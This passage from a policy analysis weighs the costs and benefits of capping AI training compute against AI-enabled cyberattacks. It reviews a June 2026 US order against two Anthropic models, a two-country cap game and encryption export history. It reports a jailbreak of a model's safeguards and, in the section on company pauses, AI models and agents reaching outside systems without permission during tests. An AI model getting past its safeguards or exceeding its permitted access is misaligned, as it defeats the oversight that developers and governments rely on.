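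Defenders also have plenty of known flaws to fix. Maintainers patched about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month between May and November. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. In the short run, a freeze would therefore do open-source defenders little harm by slowing the discovery of flaws. It would do more harm by slowing repairs, because a better model might dismiss false alarms more reliably and write patches that maintainers could trust. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, already lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them.

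Defenders would lose more over time. Developers can search new software for flaws before they release it, which attackers cannot do. Halstead and Righetti expect this advantage to start helping defenders 6 to 12 months after a better model appears, as tested software replaces old software. A cap would postpone that benefit for as long as it lasted.

### How likely the feared event has to be

A cap breaks even when

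yearly cost = fall in the yearly chance of the event × damage if it happens.

If a cap costs $90 billion a year and the feared event would cost $100 billion, the cap breaks even only if it cuts the chance of the event in a given year by 90 percentage points, for example from 95% to 5%. No evidence on worms supports a cut that large. Even assuming that hackers could freely download a model that writes elite exploits, the typical expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 41%.

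A cap breaks even on an event that would cost $5 trillion if it lowers the chance of that event by only 1.8 percentage points, say from 2.3% to 0.5%. The table shows the break-even fall for several costs of a cap. The first two costs are the middle estimates for the United States in the first year and by the end of the fifth, and the last is the high estimate for the end of the fifth.

| Yearly cost of the cap | $10 billion event | $100 billion event | $5 trillion event |
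|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 60 points | 6 points | 0.12 points |
| $62 billion | impossible | 62 points | 1.2 points |
| $90 billion | impossible | 90 points | 1.8 points |
| $315 billion | impossible | impossible | 6.3 points |

A short cap is much easier to justify. Against a $100 billion worm, a one-year cap would break even at 6 points, so the superforecasters' 10-point difference would be enough if the cap eliminated all of that difference. But this compares American costs with worldwide damage. If a quarter of the damage fell on the United States, the country's break-even point would rise to 24 points. A one-year delay would also prevent less than the full difference.

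A government would have little basis for claiming that a cap would produce a 1.8-point fall. The typical survey respondent saw about a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026 without further AI progress. Stronger AI would have to multiply that chance 19-fold for a cap to remove 1.8 points. If it only tripled the chance, as the superforecasters expected for $10 billion worms, the cap would remove 0.2 points, worth $10 billion a year. A $5 trillion loss is also more than thirty times Halstead and Righetti's upper figure for a worm today, so it would probably take something worse, such as electricity and payments failing across several countries for weeks.

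A cap could reduce several kinds of harm at once, and a fair test adds the savings together. It also subtracts any harm the cap causes by holding back defenders. With invented figures, the sum might look like this:

| Harm | Damage | Fall in yearly chance | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide worm | $100 billion | 10 points | $10 billion |
| Long failure of power and payments | $5 trillion | 1 point | $50 billion |
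| More break-ins at ordinary companies | $20 billion | 100 points | $20 billion |
| Attacks through flaws that better models would have helped repair | $10 billion | −50 points | −$5 billion |
| Total | | | $75 billion |

The cap's savings fall $15 billion short of its cost. It would break even if it lowered the chance of the long failure by 1.3 percentage points instead of 1. Neither the historical record nor a survey of about twenty people is precise enough to resolve a difference of 0.3 points in the chance of something that has never happened. A cap would also reduce dangers unrelated to hacking, which matter more to Scher and colleagues. A government that wanted a cap for those reasons would not need the cyber savings to cover the whole cost.

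Estimates of economic damage include repairs, but they also leave out deaths, such as those of patients who go untreated when an attack disables a hospital. WannaCry disrupted English hospitals, and NotPetya encrypted nearly every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, the missing $15 billion equals about 1,150 deaths a year. A cap would prevent that many on average if it cut one percentage point from the yearly chance of an attack that killed 115,000 people. To justify the full $90 billion through lives saved alone, it would have to prevent about 6,900 deaths a year.

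## Whether governments would accept a cap

No government has capped training compute. The closest any has come was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because of their hacking ability and Anthropic took both off the market. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

### The June 2026 order

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came three days after the models' release, based on dates in the company's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It kept selling its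 older models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

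The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

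Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the weakness narrow and later reported that several weaker models, including competitors' products, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order barely hindered criminals, who could have used the models still on sale. But Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, and Sacks rejected the idea that any way of gaining access to a cyberweapon could be minor.

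The White House may have had another motive. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms for lifting the restrictions in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. It promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, as well as staff and computing power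 for joint research.

None of these terms made the models less capable. The government settled for a filter and closer supervision, and programmers got the stronger coding agent back.

### What the halt cost

Nobody has published a measured loss from the June order. Anthropic listed the order among the business risks in its share prospectus, where it warned of damage to its reputation but gave no amount. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning of "material revenue losses" from the same prospectus, but that warning concerns an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

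A rough calculation suggests the lost sales were small. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, and customers spent half of that money on older Claude models instead. Both fractions are guesses, but under them the company would have lost about $115 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue.

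The loss to customers was probably modest too. In the middle case for the national loss, a new round of models is worth $21 billion a year to the American economy. Eighteen days of that is about $1 billion, but only if every programmer had been getting the full benefit from the first day. Customers had only had access to Fable 5 for three days, so few companies could have come to rely on it.

### Why 18 days says little about a lasting cap

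The order restricted who could use two finished products, but Anthropic could still train new ones, and it released Opus 5 in July. A training cap would leave existing products available and limit new ones. Customers would notice nothing on the first day, but the loss would grow as they went without models that developers would otherwise have released.

In the cost formula, the loss from a cap grows with the square of its length. A five-year cap would last about 100 times as long as the 18-day June halt, but it would cost about 10,000 times as much as a cap of that length. In the middle case, the 18-day cap would cost $15 million and the five-year cap $155 billion. A government's acceptance of the first few weeks is therefore very weak evidence that it would accept the fifth year.

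The June order also applied to only one company. Its customers could switch to OpenAI's models or go back to Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors stood to gain. An industry-wide cap would leave customers with no newer model to switch to and give every leading AI company a reason to lobby against it.

Politically, though, a cap might be easier to accept than a recall. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it interrupted people's work, and they complained at once. Under a cap, the more capable model is never built, so nobody can complain about losing a particular repair it would have made. A cap's costs are large but hard to see, and governments often tolerate such costs for years. The companies would see them clearly, however, and have money to spend on publicizing them.

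Lutnick was also able to end the controls with a letter. A government that can reverse a measure within days risks little by trying it. An international cap would be harder to leave because other countries would have given something up in return, so a government would want much better evidence before joining.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government wanted to inspect strong models before release but did not want to stop companies from building them. Sobhan reports that an executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to thorough safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers",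 according to CNA. The delay affected one launch, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September.

Later that month, leading technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that its harmful side needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A cap agreed with other countries would clearly be regulation of this kind.

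The US government favours limits on compute when they apply to China. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit. American officials evidently accept that less compute means weaker AI, but they want to weaken China's AI rather than their own.

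President Xi spoke more warmly about cooperation. He called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and in July he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. But "shared rules" could mean almost anything, and Xi did not propose a ceiling on training in either speech as reported. China's developers have less access to advanced chips than American ones, so a ceiling at today's frontier might not restrict them much at first. China might therefore do well to offer one, though an offer to halt further growth in its own AI companies would be more surprising.

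The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had started. The countries are setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet).

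In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that some minimum guardrails for AI would be good. Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

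An incident channel would be useful after an attack because each side could explain its systems' actions before the other retaliated, but neither side could use it to see how much compute the other was using. Shared testing methods are a little closer to what verifying a cap would require, since a country checking a rival's models would need tests that both trusted.

The European Union's AI Act already uses training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, but it does not cap that compute. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must normally assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, but this power does not extend to training. In response to the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access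 a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI, Sobhan reports. Governments that agree will want more training at home.

Britain has no legal limit on training either. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation, and Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A government can use such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, but only once the model exists.

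### Two countries and one ceiling

The gap between American enthusiasm for limiting Chinese compute and American hostility to global rules is easier to understand with a simple model. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to cap training. The figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year:

- A cap costs the country that adopts it 60 in software it goes without, close to the middle estimate for the United States after five years.
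- Each country's cap prevents 40 of cyber damage at home and 40 in the other country.
- A country that caps alone also loses 30 to its rival in foreign sales and military advantage.

| | B caps | B does not cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | A +20, B +20 | A −50, B +70 |
| **A does not cap** | A +70, B −50 | A 0, B 0 |

If both governments cap, each pays 60 and avoids 80 of damage, which leaves it 20 better off than if neither did. If only A caps, it pays 60, avoids 40 of damage and loses 30 of business and influence to B, which leaves it 50 worse off. B gains that 30 and also avoids 40 of damage because of A's cap.

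Now suppose both have promised to cap and B cheats. B moves from +20 to +70, a gain of 50. If A is not capping, B also does 50 better by not capping, since it stays at 0 instead of falling to −50. Either way, the advantage of not capping is

L − h + m = 60 − 40 + 30 = 50,

where L is the software lost, h is the damage prevented at home and m is what a lone capper loses to its rival. Both governments can see that a joint cap would leave them better off, and each still has a reason to stay out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

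However, 40 is a high estimate of the damage a cap would prevent. Halstead and Righetti's model put the damage that stronger AI would add through worms at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Worms are only one kind of attack, so a cap might prevent more than this. If each cap prevented 10 at home and 10 abroad, a joint cap would leave each country 40 worse off than no cap. This would no longer be a dilemma, because neither government would want the agreement even if it trusted the other completely, so inspections would not help.

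With the other figures unchanged, a joint cap benefits each country only if each country's cap prevents more than 30 of damage at home and the same amount abroad. A country that caps alone benefits only if its cap prevents more than 90 at home. The cyber evidence so far gives governments no good reason to think their caps would prevent more than 30, so they lack a reason to agree to a joint cap even if they trusted each other not to cheat.

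Real countries are also unequal. American companies lead in AI, and a cap would stop the leader from advancing while the follower catches up. Suppose that, in the original example, this shifts 30 from A, the leader, to B even when both obey the cap. A then ends up at −10 and B at +50, so A refuses the agreement even though it would benefit the two countries combined.

B could offer A a concession to join. Any concession worth between 10 and 50 would leave both better off, and it would not have to be cash. China and the United States already bargain over trade, with tariff cuts planned on about $30 billion of goods on each side, according to BigGo Finance. But the United States could also try to keep its lead by restricting China's access to chips without limiting its own companies. As long as American officials think that works, China would have to offer a great deal to get the United States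 to join.

### What could change a government's mind

Verification helps if the joint cap is worth having in the first place. In the original table, a cheat gains 50 a year until the other side notices. After that, suppose both drop their caps and each loses the 20 a year it was getting from the agreement. Under a five-year agreement, a country that expects to be caught after t years breaks even by cheating when

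50t = 20 × (5 − t), so t ≈ 1.4 years.

A government does better to comply with the cap if inspectors would catch cheating within about 17 months. With one year of the agreement left, they would have to catch it within about three and a half months, because a government caught cheating would have little future benefit left to lose. An early end date keeps the cost of the cap down but makes cheating more tempting, unless the governments expect to renew the agreement.

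A country that broke the cap would struggle to hide the commercial gains, because it would have to let its companies use the forbidden coding model. Foreign competitors would soon notice software that nobody could have written under the cap. A spy agency that trained a model to break into foreign networks could keep it secret, and might train it at a site too small for satellites to spot. Inspection would therefore do more to protect a rival's software industry than to prevent the secret hacking that the cap was meant to stop.

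A major attack would raise governments' estimates of the damage a cap prevents, perhaps very quickly, but they might still choose a different response. The United States kept collecting exploits after WannaCry and NotPetya, although both worms had used stolen American ones. In late 2017 it published its rules for deciding which flaws to keep secret and which to report to the software's makers. After an AI-driven attack as large as those two, governments would probably begin with measures that cost them less than a cap, such as withdrawing a particular model or forcing companies to install patches faster.

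An attack that cut off power and payments for weeks might lead a government to accept a cap. If the public were angry, it would not wait for evidence that the benefits covered the cost. A limit on training would be a more natural response if the attack came from a leading domestic company's system than if it came from a freely downloadable foreign model. After an attack from a foreign model, voters might demand tougher action against the country that produced it and see no reason to restrain their own companies.

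Countries could also share the losses. In the table, a country that keeps to the cap loses at most 50, and 30 of that comes from becoming less competitive with its rival. If members refused to buy from any country that broke the cap, that country would gain less and the one that complied would lose less. With m at zero, the advantage of not capping falls from 50 to 20.

Governments accepted a similar limit in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase down chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer but were useful in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Every country eventually joined. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, which made giving them up much easier to accept. By contrast, a company that wants a better coding agent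 than today's could only substitute more hours from programmers under a cap.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest historical parallel is American policy on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Businesses wanted it to protect payments and company secrets. As with coding ability, officials could not weaken encryption for their targets without weakening it for ordinary customers abroad.

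In the 1990s, companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to one message this way in eight days, using idle time on a group of ordinary computers. The browser maker Netscape offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, and sold the 40-bit version to everyone else.

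The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it took commercial encryption off the munitions list and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits on ordinary retail products. By then the controls had become less effective, because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and more costly, because shops and banks needed it to do business online.

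A training cap could have the same outcome, because coding agents are becoming more valuable and better methods will let more developers train them to a given level of skill with less compute. But this history also shows that a security agency can keep a commercially painful rule in place for years, even when companies object, as American encryption companies did throughout the decade.

A cap on AI training would be easier to police than the US export controls on strong encryption, at least if it is set high, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Encryption was only mathematics, and supporters of one program, PGP, got round the controls by printing its source code in a book and shipping the book abroad. But a cap would be harder for governments to accept because it would hold back their own voters and companies, whereas Americans could still use strong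 encryption at home while the export controls were in force.

The weakened encryption also remained in products after the export rules were repealed. In 2015, fifteen years after the repeal, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick them into using it. The policy was meant to expose foreign messages, but it had left American customers vulnerable too. A cap could have a similar lasting effect, because flaws left unrepaired under it would remain in software after the cap ended.

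### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control hacking tools directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its members include Russia and the United States but not China, and each writes its own export control law. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to their list, mainly because European companies were selling spying tools to repressive governments.

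The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and security companies objected at once. Their staff shared exploits across borders every day to test and repair products. The proposal might have required a company to get a licence before an engineer in California could send details of a dangerous flaw to a colleague in London. The Commerce Department never put that version into force. The members amended the international text in December 2017 to exempt people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and the United States did not issue a new rule until 2021.

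The American rule came eight years after the agreement, even though it covered a specialised product with a small market. Coding agents have far more customers and far richer sellers. However, the members did eventually accept a version that exempted defenders. Filters and controls on who may use a model can include such an exemption, but a ceiling on training compute cannot. This is probably why the June order ended with a filter.

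### Company pauses and calls for a slower pace

Restraint has more support than Trump's speeches suggest, including from some of the companies that would lose sales. In September, for example, Amodei called for a slower pace. Even while protesting the June order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. After the reversal, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer.

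Companies have also stopped work at their own expense. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models entered outside systems without permission during tests. It separately delayed the first stage of training for an advanced new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, after its agents reached systems without permission.

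These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive. They also allow a rough estimate of what a slowdown would cost. If every developer released its next models one month late and then continued at the old speed, American programmers would always be a month behind where they would have been. In the middle case, a year's progress in models is worth $21 billion a year, so a one-month delay would cost about $1.75 billion a year and a six-month delay $10.5 billion a year. Governments might well consider these amounts worth paying for more time to test models and fix software. A five-year freeze, by contrast, would leave programmers about three years behind by the end, at a cost of $62 billion a year, and the gap would still be widening.

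Companies probably wouldn't accept even that without a law. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warned investors that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). Companies list many risks in a prospectus because they can be sued over those they leave out, so this warning may not show how worried Anthropic is. But it fits the payoff table, in which each company would rather slow down with everyone else than slow down alone.

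The company with the best model also has a self-interested reason to support universal rules. It loses little if every company stops, and it may gain if the rules are expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Governments should be careful about treating its support as proof that the cost is low, because most of the loss would fall on its customers, who haven't agreed to the rules.

The US government has shown that it will act against a valuable model on cyber grounds. Within three days of a launch, it acted against one of the country's most successful companies on evidence that the company thought trivial. Sobhan reports that at the end of that month the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If officials come to believe that comparison, they may stop weighing AI's dangers against software sales, just as they don't weigh the economic costs and benefits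 of banning private nuclear weapons.

A cap above the size of today's training runs would be the easiest for governments to accept, because it would cost nothing at first. A limit of ten times the largest current run, for example, would not bind for about 1.4 years. Governments could use that time to set up and test inspections. They could also learn more about how stronger models affect attackers and defenders before anyone had to give up a better coding agent. But they might accept the limit because it was painless and then raise it as soon as it began to bind.
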